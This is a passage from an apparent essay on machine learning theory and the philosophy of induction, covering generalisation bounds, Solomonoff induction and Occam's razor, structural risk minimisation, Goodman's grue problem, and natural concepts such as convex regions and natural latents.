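Wilson argues that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". His main evidence is that much simpler models show the same effects. A polynomial of degree 150 can fit pure noise, but if the penalty on the coefficient of x^j increases with j, it fits a straight line to points that lie on one. Gaussian processes, an older statistical method, reproduce the experiment with partly random labels. He calls what these models share a *soft inductive bias*, a preference for simpler solutions among those that fit, without ruling any out. Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds, whose basic ideas are decades old, give stronger guarantees for simpler solutions.

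Zhang and colleagues concluded that no one had yet found a precise measure by which such huge models are simple, and they repeated in 2021 that generalisation still requires rethinking. Wilson argues that the length of a model's compressed description is such a measure. Qiu and colleagues strengthened his case in 2026 by finding that, at equal loss, larger models compress to smaller files.

Nagarajan and Kolter set a higher standard, which requires a bound to be small, shrink as the network gets larger, grow when labels are random, shrink with more data as fast as the actual error does, and apply to the network as trained. The compression bounds for language models do well on the first two criteria, but they usually apply to a rounded copy or an imitation of the trained network. They also certify a network only after training and do not explain why training finds one that compresses well.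 Wilson grants that it is still an open question why larger models seem biased towards simpler solutions. He doubts that SGD is essential, because researchers have found that drawing weights at random until some fit the data can give competitive results on new examples.

Wilson seems right that true risk is still an adequate definition of generalising to examples of the same kind, and that older bounds can distinguish learning from memorising. We lack a theory of which solutions training finds, and a new definition of generalisation would not supply one.

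### Data unlike the training data

There is a better case for a new definition when the new examples come from a different source. Sterkenburg notes that such a *distribution shift* threatens the definition of true risk itself, which refers to a single distribution. Suppose the training examples come from D, and the examples in use come from D′. We can say that a learner A *generalises from D to D′*, with tolerances ε and δ, if for a sample S of m examples from D

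P[L_D′(A(S)) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

Without an assumption that connects D and D′, no amount of data from D can guarantee this. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a well-known bound in 2010. For every rule h in a class H,

L_D′(h) ≤ L_D(h) + disc(D, D′) + J.

The *discrepancy* disc(D, D′) is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in H, between the probability that the two rules disagree under D and under D′. J is the smallest value of L_D(g) + L_D′(g) for any g in H. To prove the bound, let g be the rule that attains J. Under D′, h is wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree. Replacing D′ by D changes the probability that h and g disagree by at most disc(D, D′), and under D they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

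Suppose a learner trains on numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, uses threshold rules, and in deployment has to label numbers spread evenly between 0.2 and 1. The discrepancy is 0.2. If the same threshold is correct in both settings, J = 0, and the bound guarantees that a rule with a risk of 0.01 in training has a risk of at most 0.21 in deployment, though the actual risk can't exceed 0.0125. If instead the correct threshold in training is 0.6 and every label is reversed in deployment, J rises to 0.9 and the bound exceeds 1. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the discrepancy, but they can't distinguish these two cases, because J depends on the labels in deployment. Without those labels, one must assume that some rule in H does well in both settings.

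Even when J = 0, a high-capacity class can make the discrepancy so large that the bound is vacuous. In Ada and Ben's case, D covers six strings and D′ the two that the trainer withheld. Some pairs among the 256 rules agree on all six strings and disagree on both of the others, so the discrepancy is 1 and the bound is vacuous. A class of networks that can fit random labels is likely to contain many such pairs. Training may find either member of a pair, depending on the architecture, the optimiser and the other choices that AISI groups together as inductive biases, and the bound takes none of these into account.

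## What makes one hypothesis simpler than another, and why prefer it?

Many hypotheses usually fit the same data, so a learner has to prefer some to others. *Occam's razor* is the advice to prefer the simple ones. Whether this is good advice depends on what "simple" means and how the preference is supposed to help. One main definition measures a single hypothesis by the length of its description, and the other measures a class of hypotheses by how many patterns it can fit. The first is part of a search for a general formula for induction, which Carnap had also tried to find.

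### Carnap's rule and Putnam's objection

Suppose each observation has one of k possible outcomes, and outcome i has occurred n_i times in n observations. Carnap's rule sets the probability that the next outcome is i at

(n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ),

where λ is a positive number chosen in advance. The learner behaves as if it had already made λ imaginary observations, divided equally among the outcomes. With k = 2, λ = 2 and 9 successes in 10 trials, the probability of another success is 10/12, or about 0.83. With λ close to 0 it is close to the observed frequency of 0.9, and with λ = 100 it is only 0.54.

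The rule uses how often each outcome has occurred and ignores the order. If the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1 for ever, its predictions stay near 1/2, although most people would notice the pattern quickly. Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that adding a test for alternation, or any similar repair, would not be enough. He required an inductive method to be computable and to detect every computable pattern eventually, but no method can do both.

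Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that no computable predictor detects every computable pattern. Given any program that turns the outcomes so far into a probability for the next one, we can build a sequence in which each outcome is whichever of 0 and 1 the program gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. This sequence is computable, because the procedure for building it is itself a program. But the original program never gives the actual outcome a probability above 1/2, so it never detects the pattern. For Carnap's rule with λ = 2, the procedure produces 0, 1, 0, 1, …. For a rule that also tests for alternation, it produces some other computable sequence.

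Putnam also wanted a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, which requires at least arithmetic. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that this requirement makes the conflict worse. In Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's 1982 framework, every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0. If a formula of arithmetic could define these probabilities, then "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Tarski proved impossible. The probabilities are therefore not definable in arithmetic, and therefore not computable. When Mercier and colleagues replaced truth with provability, they obtained probabilities that are definable but still not computable.

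### Weighting programs by length

Ray Solomonoff's proposal of 1964 is easiest to understand as a way of combining predictors. Let μ₁, μ₂, … be possible sources of a sequence of bits, where μ_i(x) is the probability that a sequence from source i begins with x. Give each source a positive weight w(i), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and predict with the mixture

ξ(x) = Σ w(i) μ_i(x).

A predictor's *log loss* is the sum of −log₂ p over the outcomes that occurred, where p is the probability it gave to each one. Since ξ(x) is at least w(i) μ_i(x), the mixture's loss exceeds that of source i by at most log₂(1/w(i)) bits, however long the sequence is. For example, if a source has weight 1/1,024, the mixture's loss is at most 10 bits greater than that source's.

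Solomonoff based the weights on the length of programs. Fix a *universal machine* U, which can run any program, and write programs as strings of bits so that no program is the beginning of another. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

A very short program can print a string of a million zeros. There are too few short programs to print most other strings. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings of any given length can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

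The *universal prior* M(x) is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with x if its input consists of fair coin tosses. In other words,

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum is over every input p that makes the machine print x, and perhaps more, when no shorter beginning of p does so. Each extra bit of input halves the weight. The universal prior therefore specifies how likely each rule is, which the first section's conjecture about short programs left open.

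If the data come from a source μ whose probabilities a program can compute, then the total expected squared error of M's predictions satisfies

Σ E[(M(1 | x) − μ(1 | x))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ),

where the sum is over all steps, x is the sequence so far and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ's probabilities. (This is exact if μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)) in the mixture. For the coin-toss definition, one has to add a constant.) To prove it, note that the mixture's expected extra loss is at most K(μ) bits, or K(μ) ln 2 in natural units, and that the squared error at each step is at most half the extra loss expected there. For a 1,000-bit source, the bound is about 347. Since it covers infinitely many predictions, the errors must shrink towards zero. The expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more is at most about 34,700, though the bound doesn't indicate when they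 occur.

The theorem gives better bounds for simpler sources, but it doesn't justify Occam's razor, because the proof uses only the weight of the source, not the length of its program. With other weights, the bound is ½ ln(1/w(μ)), so arbitrarily giving one particular 1,000-bit source a weight of 1/2 yields a bound of 0.35 for that source. The universal prior does well on simple sources because it gives them more weight, and the theorem gives no reason to think that simple sources are more common in nature.

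Sterkenburg considers two senses in which such a predictor might be universal. In the first, it succeeds on every computable source, which is enough only if nature is computable. In the second, it predicts almost as well as any computable predictor on every sequence. The second sense assumes nothing about nature and resembles Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach argued that induction may fail but will succeed if any method does. The mixture of all computable predictors is universal in both senses, but it is not itself computable, by Putnam's argument, so no one could use it.

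### The price of universality

Kolmogorov complexity is not computable either. Suppose a 1,000-bit program could compute K. A slightly longer program could then search through all strings in order and print the first with complexity above 10,000 bits. But that program would itself be far shorter than 10,000 bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. One can approximate K(x) from above by running more and more programs for longer and longer and keeping the shortest that has printed x. But no program can always determine whether the shortest has been found, because a shorter one that is still running may yet print x.

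Leonid Levin made the theory rigorous around 1970 by widening the class of sources. The problem he faced also arises for functions on the whole numbers, where no program can list all the computable functions that give an answer for every input. If a program could, we could define a new function that takes input i, applies the i-th function on the list to i and adds 1. This function would be computable and always give an answer, yet it would differ from every function on the list. A program can list all the computable functions if the list includes those that run forever on some inputs. The contradiction then no longer arises, because the new function may be undefined at the input where it would have differed from a function on the list.

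Similarly, Levin allowed sources whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below and may add up to less than 1, because a program may stop printing. A program can list these sources, and a suitable mixture M of them belongs to the same class. But the predicted probability that 1 follows the string x is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), and approximating both numbers from below does not bound the error in their ratio. The predictions are therefore still not computable, so Solomonoff induction meets Putnam's first condition only by violating the second.

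### Simple on which machine?

Complexity also depends on the machine U. The *invariance theorem* limits this dependence. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The proof uses one interpreter that lets U run V's programs and another that lets V run U's. Adding either interpreter to a program lengthens the program by a fixed amount that does not depend on x.

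For a fixed pair of machines, c matters less as objects become more complex, but it can be arbitrarily large for other pairs. Suppose s is a string of a million coin tosses, and V is a machine that prints s when given the program "1" and runs the remaining bits on U when given any program that starts with 0. V is universal, and no string's complexity is more than one bit higher on V than on U. But the complexity of s is 1 on V, while on U it is almost certainly about a million. The same method could make Ben's table of examples simpler than the odd-ones rule, or "grue" simpler than "green" (an example the next section returns to).

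The error bound changes too. If a source takes 1,000 bits to describe on one machine and 2,000 on another, the bound rises from 347 to 693. Both predictors still converge to the true probabilities if the source is computable. But Sterkenburg notes that for any two predictors of Levin's kind, there are other sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) concludes that, without a principled choice of machine, the method either depends on a subjective choice of language or is essentially uncomputable. These problems are connected because the guarantee that different machines lead to the same predictions applies to the uncomputable ideal. By Putnam's argument, any computable approximation fails on some computable sequence, and different approximations may fail on different sequences. With an approximation, more data may therefore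 not remove the effect of the initial choice of machine.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller tried to find a natural choice of machine, based on the idea that an unnatural computer should be hard for other computers to emulate. Suppose a universal machine reads random bits. These may eventually form an interpreter that makes it behave like a different machine, which then reads more random bits. This defines a random walk among machines. If A turns into B with probability 1/8 at each step, and B into A with probability 1/2, the walk spends 80% of its time at A in the long run, so A is the more natural of the two. These long-run shares form a *stationary distribution*. If one existed for all universal machines, using it to average over them would give each string a probability that didn't depend on anyone's choice of machine.

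Müller proved that no such distribution exists, because the random walk has a symmetry. Any computable permutation of the output strings can be applied to every machine. An interpreter that makes A behave like B also makes the permuted A behave like the permuted B, so the permutation leaves the walk's probabilities unchanged. A machine and its permuted versions must therefore have the same long-run share. But each machine has infinitely many permuted versions, so their shares can add up to at most 1 only if every share is 0.

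Müller thinks every other attempt to remove the constants must fail for the same reason. He found that restricting the walk to some smaller sets of machines can remove part of the dependence. But someone then has to choose the set, and it is hard to see what could justify that choice except a prior view about which machines are natural.

### Simplicity as a property of a class

Capacity avoids this problem by measuring whole classes of hypotheses. The VC dimension depends only on which labellings a class can produce, so it remains the same however one writes down the rules. In 2024 Sterkenburg argued that it is a reasonable measure of simplicity, because a class with low capacity fits fewer possible patterns. (It does change if one redefines what counts as a single input.)

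The two definitions can conflict. The family of sine rules from an earlier section has a short description and only one parameter, but its VC dimension is infinite. A class of ten rules that each take a million bits to describe has a VC dimension of at most 3. Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni therefore prefer to treat VC dimension as an alternative to simplicity.

Sterkenburg bases what he calls the core argument for Occam's razor on the fundamental theorem. Only a simple class of rules guarantees that training error is a good guide to true risk and that the learner will find nearly the best rule in the class. We should want these guarantees, so we should keep the class simple. He calls this a *means-ends* argument because it recommends simplicity as a means to accurate prediction and does not assume that the truth is simple.

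Followed to the end, this advice would leave a class with a single rule and nothing to learn. The risk of the learned rule ĥ has two parts:

L_D(ĥ) = min L_D(h) + [L_D(ĥ) − min L_D(h)],

where the minimum is over the class. The first part is the error of the best rule available, and the second is the cost of failing to find it. A smaller class makes it easier to control the second part but may increase the first. The theory provides bounds only for the second, so the learner needs some knowledge of the subject to decide how small a class it can afford.

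In 1987 Blumer and colleagues argued that a learner who finds a short rule that fits the data will probably predict well, because there are few short rules. Daniel Herrmann objected in 2020 with an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which selects from small classes of rules with long descriptions and has a parallel guarantee. This is possible because the bound for finite classes depends on how many rules the class contains, whatever their length. If a class of 1,024 rules contains a perfect one, 231 examples are enough for an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, whether these are the 1,024 shortest rules or 1,024 rules of a million bits each. Judea Pearl had made much the same point in 1978, when he wrote that simplicity was only incidental to such results.

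Sterkenburg accepts this objection for individual hypotheses. The objection does not affect his own argument, because Herrmann's small classes are simple in terms of capacity. But the core argument then gives no reason to prefer a straight line to a complicated curve. It only supports choosing from a small class, and a small class can consist of complicated curves.

### Trading fit for simplicity

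The core argument also helps little when no small class seems likely to contain a good rule. *Structural risk minimisation* (SRM), which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in the 1970s, lets the data help to choose the class. The learner starts with a sequence of classes H₁, H₂, …, each with a finite VC dimension d_n, and weights w(n) that add up to at most 1. One applies uniform convergence to each class with a chance of failure of w(n)δ, dividing up δ as in the previous section's bound for weighted hypotheses. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h in every class H_n then satisfies

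L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + c√((d_n + ln(1/w(n)) + ln(1/δ)) / m),

for some constant c. SRM picks the rule for which the right-hand side is smallest, so it accepts a worse fit to the data if the rule comes from a simpler class. Adding a penalty of this kind to the training error is called *regularisation*.

For example, suppose two classes have VC dimensions of 10 and 100 and equal weights, with δ = 0.05 and c = 1. The best rule in the smaller class has a training error of 12%, and the best in the larger class has 7%. With 10,000 examples, the penalties are 0.037 and 0.102, so the totals are 0.157 and 0.172, and SRM picks the rule from the smaller class. If the training errors stay the same with 40,000 examples, the penalties halve, the totals become 0.139 and 0.121, and SRM picks the rule from the larger class.

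In 2026 Sterkenburg extended his means-ends argument to this method. A learner that uses a class too rich for the core argument can still have a weaker guarantee, in which the number of examples it needs depends on the rule it is compared with. He argues that the learner must accept a worse fit to the data in exchange for a simpler hypothesis to have this guarantee.

In support, he proves that empirical risk minimisation never has this guarantee if the VC dimension is infinite. He takes any rule h in the class, any large sample size m, and 2m equally likely inputs that the class shatters. Each label agrees with h with probability 2/3. In a sample of m examples, about 60% will be inputs that appear only once, and about a third of these will have the wrong label. A learner that minimises empirical risk fits all of these wrong labels, so its risk on new examples exceeds that of h by at least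 1/48 with probability above 1/45, however large m is. Sterkenburg acknowledges that this rules out only one method. Some other method might have equally good guarantees without trading fit for simplicity, and he mentions cross-validation (testing candidate rules on data withheld from training) as a possible example.

### Does the argument assume what it should prove?

The theorem behind SRM holds for any sequence of classes chosen before the learner sees the data, so putting linear rules before wavy ones, or the reverse, gives a valid guarantee. In 2022, Falco Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues compared SRM with empirical risk minimisation, using one simple and one complex class. They derived better bounds for SRM when the data came from the simple class and worse bounds when the data came from the complex one. The philosopher John Norton argues that appeals to simplicity in induction always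 stand in for particular facts about the subject. If he is right, the argument for simplicity is circular, because simplicity helps only when the truth is simple in the chosen sense.

Sterkenburg replies that a learner can gain a lot from structural risk minimisation (SRM) if it is lucky and loses little if it is not. He considers 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal weights. If the best rule is in the class of dimension 25, SRM's error term is about 56% of that for empirical risk minimisation over the largest class. If the best rule is only in the largest class, SRM's error term is about 2% larger. SRM has the better bound for 95 of the 100 classes.

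The learner also gets some indication of whether its choice of sequence was lucky. Training error is a reliable guide to true risk for classes early in the sequence, so if SRM picks a rule with low training error from an early class, the learner has some reason to trust it. If SRM picks a rule with high training error, or one from very late in the sequence, the sequence was probably badly chosen, and the learner can start again with another.

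This reply seems to answer the charge of circularity, but it only gives a learner a reason to rank its classes in advance and penalise those with higher capacity. It doesn't justify ranking polynomials by degree, because it applies equally to a sequence that starts with Herrmann's complicated rules. Sterkenburg agrees that the theory can't justify ranking by degree. He also leaves open how the argument applies to neural networks that generalise well without explicit regularisation.

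### Fewer changes of mind

Kevin Kelly, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that such arguments concern prediction, whereas Occam's razor should help scientists find the true theory. He also objects that the arguments depend on noise in the data, because he thinks the connection between simplicity and truth should hold without it. His own justification for the razor comes from the tradition of Putnam and Gold, in which a method should eventually settle on the right answer.

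The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* illustrates this approach with an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time. A bold method answers "all ravens are black" after the first black raven and gives up this answer only if another colour appears, so it changes its answer at most once and always settles on the right one for the ravens observed. A sceptical method that never goes beyond the evidence gives no answer if every raven is black. A third method starts with "not all ravens are black". To be sure of settling on the truth, it must switch after enough black ravens and switch back if a white one then appears, so it can change its answer twice.

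Kelly generalised this into a proof that preferring the simplest answer compatible with the evidence minimises changes of mind in the worst case. Suppose a physicist wants to know how many kinds of particle there are, and each kind will appear eventually. The simplest answer is always the number seen so far. If there are three kinds, a physicist who gives this answer changes it three times, from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3. No method that always finds the truth can guarantee fewer changes, because each new kind may appear only after the method has settled on the previous number. A physicist who guesses 3 after seeing two kinds may have to go back to 2 if nothing new appears for a long time, then return to 3 when the third kind appears, which adds two changes.

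Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this result doesn't depend on the language used to state the hypotheses, though it does depend on which sequences of observations are possible. It also doesn't assume that the truth is simple. But it gives the physicist no reason to believe that the current answer is right and no idea how long it will last, so it supports preferring simpler hypotheses only for someone who wants to avoid unnecessary reversals.

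### The weakest hypothesis

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, rejects the preference for short descriptions. In his framework, a hypothesis is a set of conditions. Its length is the number of conditions, and its *weakness* is the number of possible statements that meet them all. In one of his examples, two hypotheses fit the known cases equally well. One consists of the single condition z, which two of the six possible statements meet. The other consists of conditions j and k, and four statements meet both. Bennett recommends the second hypothesis, which is longer but weaker, on the principle that explanations should be no more specific than necessary.

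He tested this with a toy program that learned four-bit binary arithmetic from some of the 16 possible examples. The table shows the share of trials in which the learned hypothesis reproduced all 16.

| Examples seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

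The weakest hypothesis did better in every case, though the difference for addition with six examples is well within the margin of error.

Bennett also claims to prove that choosing the weakest hypothesis maximises the chance of generalising if all tasks are equally likely, but this proof is less convincing than the experiments. In it, he counts a hypothesis as generalising to any task whose correct decisions it permits, so weaker hypotheses generalise to more tasks. But by his own definition, a hypothesis that solves a task must also exclude every wrong decision. Each hypothesis then solves exactly one task for any set of situations, so a uniform distribution over tasks gives no hypothesis an advantage. The experiments do not depend on the proof, but they cover only two operations, and both length and weakness depend on the vocabulary used to write the conditions.

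## What makes a concept natural rather than arbitrary?

A learner that prefers short or weak hypotheses needs a vocabulary in which to state them. Most people would automatically include words such as "green" and "swan". The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) how much depends on the choice of vocabulary.

### Green and grue

An object is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a fixed future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but the first implies that emeralds first examined after t will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

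Examining more emeralds before t doesn't help us choose between the green and grue hypotheses. Both predict every such observation with certainty, so by Bayes' rule the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. Someone who starts out thinking the green hypothesis is a thousand times more likely than the grue one will still think so after examining a million emeralds.

Whether a concept's definition mentions a time depends on the language, so the mention of a time in the definition of "grue" isn't enough to reject it. Goodman showed this with a second word, *bleen*, for things that are blue and observed before t, or green and not observed before t. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", an object is green if it is grue and observed before t, or bleen and not observed before t, so the definition of "green" mentions a time. Preferring the shorter definition doesn't settle the matter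 either, because length also depends on the language, as it does for Kolmogorov complexity.

Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*. A predicate is entrenched to the extent that people have used it, or another predicate true of the same things, to make predictions about new cases from past ones. If two hypotheses fit the evidence but conflict, we should reject the one whose predicate is much less entrenched. This rule excludes "grue" only because people have used "green" instead, since every successful prediction they made with "green" up to t would also have succeeded with "grue". In a community that had always used "grue", people following the same rule would expect blue emeralds after t. Goodman accepted that valid induction has its roots in how people use language.

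### The ugly duckling theorem

Whether green things resemble one another more than grue things do depends on which properties we count. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if we count all of them, every pair of objects is equally similar.

If we treat a predicate as the set of objects it is true of, then n distinguishable objects give 2ⁿ predicates. A predicate that two objects share must include both of them and may include or exclude each of the other n − 2, so every pair of objects shares 2^(n−2) predicates.

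Suppose A and B are swans and D is a duckling. The eight predicates are the empty set, {A}, {B}, {D}, {A, B}, {A, D}, {B, D} and {A, B, D}. Each pair of animals shares two of them. The two swans share {A, B} and {A, B, D}, A and the duckling share {A, D} and {A, B, D}, and B and the duckling share {B, D} and {A, B, D}. "Swan" corresponds to {A, B}, while {A, D} might be "a duckling or the swan on the left".

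To make the swans more alike, we have to give "swan" more weight than "a duckling or the swan on the left". The weight can't depend only on how many objects a predicate covers, because both of these cover two, and every pair would still be equally similar. If {A, B} gets all the weight, the duckling is the odd one out, but if {A, D} gets it, swan B is. The theorem implies that similarity judgements need a source of weights, not that similarity is meaningless. Philosophers and scientists have proposed several sources.

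### Lewis's natural properties

David Lewis argued in 1983 that the world itself makes some properties more natural than others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* explains, he considered some properties *perfectly natural*. A list of which things have each perfectly natural property would describe the world completely. Lewis expected physics to play a central part in finding these properties. He ranked all other properties by how they can be defined. F is more natural than G if F has a shorter and less complex definition in a language whose only basic predicates stand for perfectly natural properties. If charge and adjacency were perfectly natural, "adjacent to something charged" would be more natural than "adjacent to an uncharged thing that is adjacent to something charged".

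One could use the ranking to weight Watanabe's classes by giving each class the naturalness of the most natural property that picks it out. The encyclopedia mentions this option but warns that it may be too simple. Different properties can pick out the same class. For example, "charged" and "charged and not a talking donkey" apply to the same things, but the first seems more natural.

If green and blue were perfectly natural, then green would have a one-word definition and grue a long one. A speaker of the grue language could make the same argument in reverse. Lewis's defenders reply that at most one of the two languages has the right basic predicates, and that green would be more natural than grue even if intelligent life had never existed. This reply excludes grue only by assuming that one vocabulary is objectively the right one, and some philosophers think such rankings merely reflect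 human purposes.

Theodore Sider raised a more technical worry in 1995. Colours are probably not perfectly natural, and a definition of green in terms of fundamental physics might be infinitely long. The definition of grue would then be infinitely long too, so the two would tie. One could still rank green as more natural because a definition of grue has to include one of green, but that no longer compares their lengths. Many philosophers still accept length as a rough guide, but it is not much use to a learner because nobody yet has a list of the perfectly natural properties.

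### Convex regions of a space of qualities

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors looked for the weights in perception. In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), he represents qualities as points in a space where distance stands for dissimilarity. Colours, for example, vary in hue, saturation and brightness. These dimensions form a single *domain*, because nothing can have a hue without also having a brightness. Gärdenfors proposes that a natural property is a *convex* region of one domain. A region C is convex if everything between two of its points also belongs to it:

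if x and y are in C, then (1 − λ)x + λy is in C for every λ between 0 and 1.

He connects this with the psychology of categories. Suppose people remember one typical example, or *prototype*, of each category and assign anything new to the category with the nearest prototype. With ordinary straight-line distance, the points nearer to prototype p than to prototype q all lie on one side of a flat boundary halfway between them. Each category contains the points that lie on its prototype's side of every such boundary. Each side of a flat boundary is convex, and so is the overlap of convex regions, so every category is convex.

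Convexity alone can supply the weights that Watanabe's theorem requires. Suppose whiteness runs from 1 to 10 in whole steps, the swans are at 9 and 10, and the duckling is at 3. If only unbroken ranges count as predicates, there are 55 predicates. A range that contains both swans must start at 9 or below and end at 10, so 9 ranges contain both. Only 6 contain the duckling and the swan at 9, and 3 contain the duckling and the swan at 10. The duckling is now the odd one out, but only because we compared the birds by whiteness.

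The best-known test of the proposal uses the World Color Survey, in which fieldworkers asked about 25 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages to name 330 colour chips. In *Natural Color Categories Are Convex Sets* (2010), the linguist Gerhard Jäger placed the chips in CIELab, a three-dimensional space designed so that distance roughly matches perceived difference. For each speaker, he found the flat boundaries that best separated the colour categories. On average, about 94% of the chips fell on the correct side of these boundaries. He had first statistically filtered out much of the variation between speakers, which probably raised the figure.

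Requiring a flat boundary between two sets of chips is a stricter test than requiring each set to include every chip that lies between its members. Almost all the chips were the most saturated available for their hue and lightness, so they lie near the surface of the colour solid. If that surface were a perfect sphere, no chip on it would lie between two others, so any set of surface chips would pass the second test, whereas two scrambled sets would be much harder to separate with a flat boundary.

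The result supports convexity as a feature of colour words, but convexity is at most part of what makes a colour category natural, because there are countless ways to divide colours into convex regions and languages use few of them. Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Naveen Khetarpal reported in 2007 that shifting a language's colour boundaries along the hue dimension usually made colours in the same category less alike, relative to colours in different categories.

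Grue fails Gärdenfors's test because it involves time as well as colour, so it isn't a region of a single domain. It isn't convex in a space that combines the two domains either. Take a typical green object first observed one year before t and a typical blue one first observed three years after t. Both are grue, but the point a third of the way from the first to the second represents an object closer to green than to blue and first observed four months after t, which is not grue.

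However, one could replace hue with a dimension that agrees with it before t and swaps green and blue afterwards. In the new space, grue is convex and green is not. Gärdenfors answers that people can't pick dimensions at will, because many are innate or come from perception, and that a property is natural only relative to such a space. This explains well why people don't use "grue", but it doesn't show that they are right not to. Natural selection may have favoured creatures whose sense of similarity led to good predictions, but all of those predictions concerned times before t.

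### Natural latents

A more recent proposal defines natural concepts by their role in predicting one part of the world from another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider models that explain observations by means of a *latent variable*, one that the modeller does not observe directly, such as the bias of a coin. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the parts of a system. A latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

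- *Mediation*: the parts are independent of one another given Λ, so P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · … · P(Xₙ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: each part determines Λ by itself, so there are functions f₁, …, fₙ with Λ = f₁(X₁) = … = fₙ(Xₙ).

For example, suppose two people have printed copies of the same list of random digits, each with its own coffee stains. The list is a natural latent because we can read it from either copy and, once we know it, we can't learn anything about one copy from the stains on the other. The first digit alone is redundant, but it doesn't mediate because the copies also agree on the remaining digits. If we add the first copy's stains to the list, the result mediates but is no longer redundant, because the second copy doesn't show those stains. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is temperature, Carnap's replacement for "warm". We can determine the temperature of a gas at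 equilibrium almost exactly from any small region, and given the temperature, the detailed states of distant regions are nearly independent.

A weaker form of redundancy requires only that Λ can be recovered after removing any one part. One roll of a loaded die is little evidence of its bias, but any 999 of 1,000 rolls give about the same estimate. In the discussion of an earlier post, also called *Natural Latents*, someone asked whether the definition could cover statistical differences, such as women being nicer than men on average. The reply was that the weaker form could, because dropping any one person from a large sample hardly changes the averages. With two parts, the two forms are the same, because removing one part leaves only the other.

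### Translation between two models

The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables, Λ_A and Λ_B, both of which satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

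Natural latents translate because each value of Λ_B determines the value of Λ_A. Given a value of Λ_B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). By redundancy, both of these equal Λ_A, so Λ_A is independent of itself and must be constant for that value of Λ_B. Redundancy is also necessary if Alice's variable has to be a function of Bob's whichever latent variable he chooses. He could choose X₁ itself, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known, or he could choose X₂, so each part must determine Alice's variable.

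Therefore, if both agents use natural latents, each agent's variable is a function of the other's, so the two variables carry the same information. Wentworth and Lorell hope this can help explain why people understand one another's words and whether an AI system's concepts can be translated into human ones. The theorem does not specify which word corresponds to which latent variable.

### A coin's bias from either half of the flips

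Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The redundancy error is the conditional *entropy* H(Λ | X_j), roughly the average number of yes-or-no answers that someone who knows X_j still needs to work out Λ. The mediation error is the information that the parts still give about each other once Λ is known. If one variable Λ mediates between two parts with error ε_med, and another variable Λ′ is redundant with error ε_red, then

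H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

*Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* gives a shorter, algebraic proof of the underlying theorem. The bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, so grouping many observations into two large parts is usually better.

Suppose Carol considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely for a coin, then flips it 2,000 times and divides the flips into two batches of 1,000. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. If the first batch has 620 heads and the second has 604, she estimates the bias as 0.62 from one and 0.604 from the other, each to within about 0.03 with 95% confidence, so she can recover it approximately from either batch. Neither batch determines the bias exactly, and specifying an exact real number takes infinitely many bits, so the redundancy error measured by entropy is infinite.

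Wentworth and Lorell's own calculation uses a coarser quantity, the median of the first batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Once the second batch is known, the remaining uncertainty about this majority averages 0.058 bits. It is small because the two batches have different majorities only about 2% of the time, when the bias is close to 1/2. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the majority to within 0.12 bits. But the majority is a poor mediator, because it accounts for only about 0.9 of the roughly 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share.

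Another measure of redundancy is how much information the first batch adds about Λ once the second is known. This measure gives the same result for the majority and a finite result for the exact bias.

| Latent variable | Shared information left unexplained | Information missing from the second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Majority in the first batch | 2.9 bits | 0.06 bits |
| Share of heads in the first batch, in ten equal ranges | 1.0 bits | 0.4 bits |
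| Exact bias of the coin | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |

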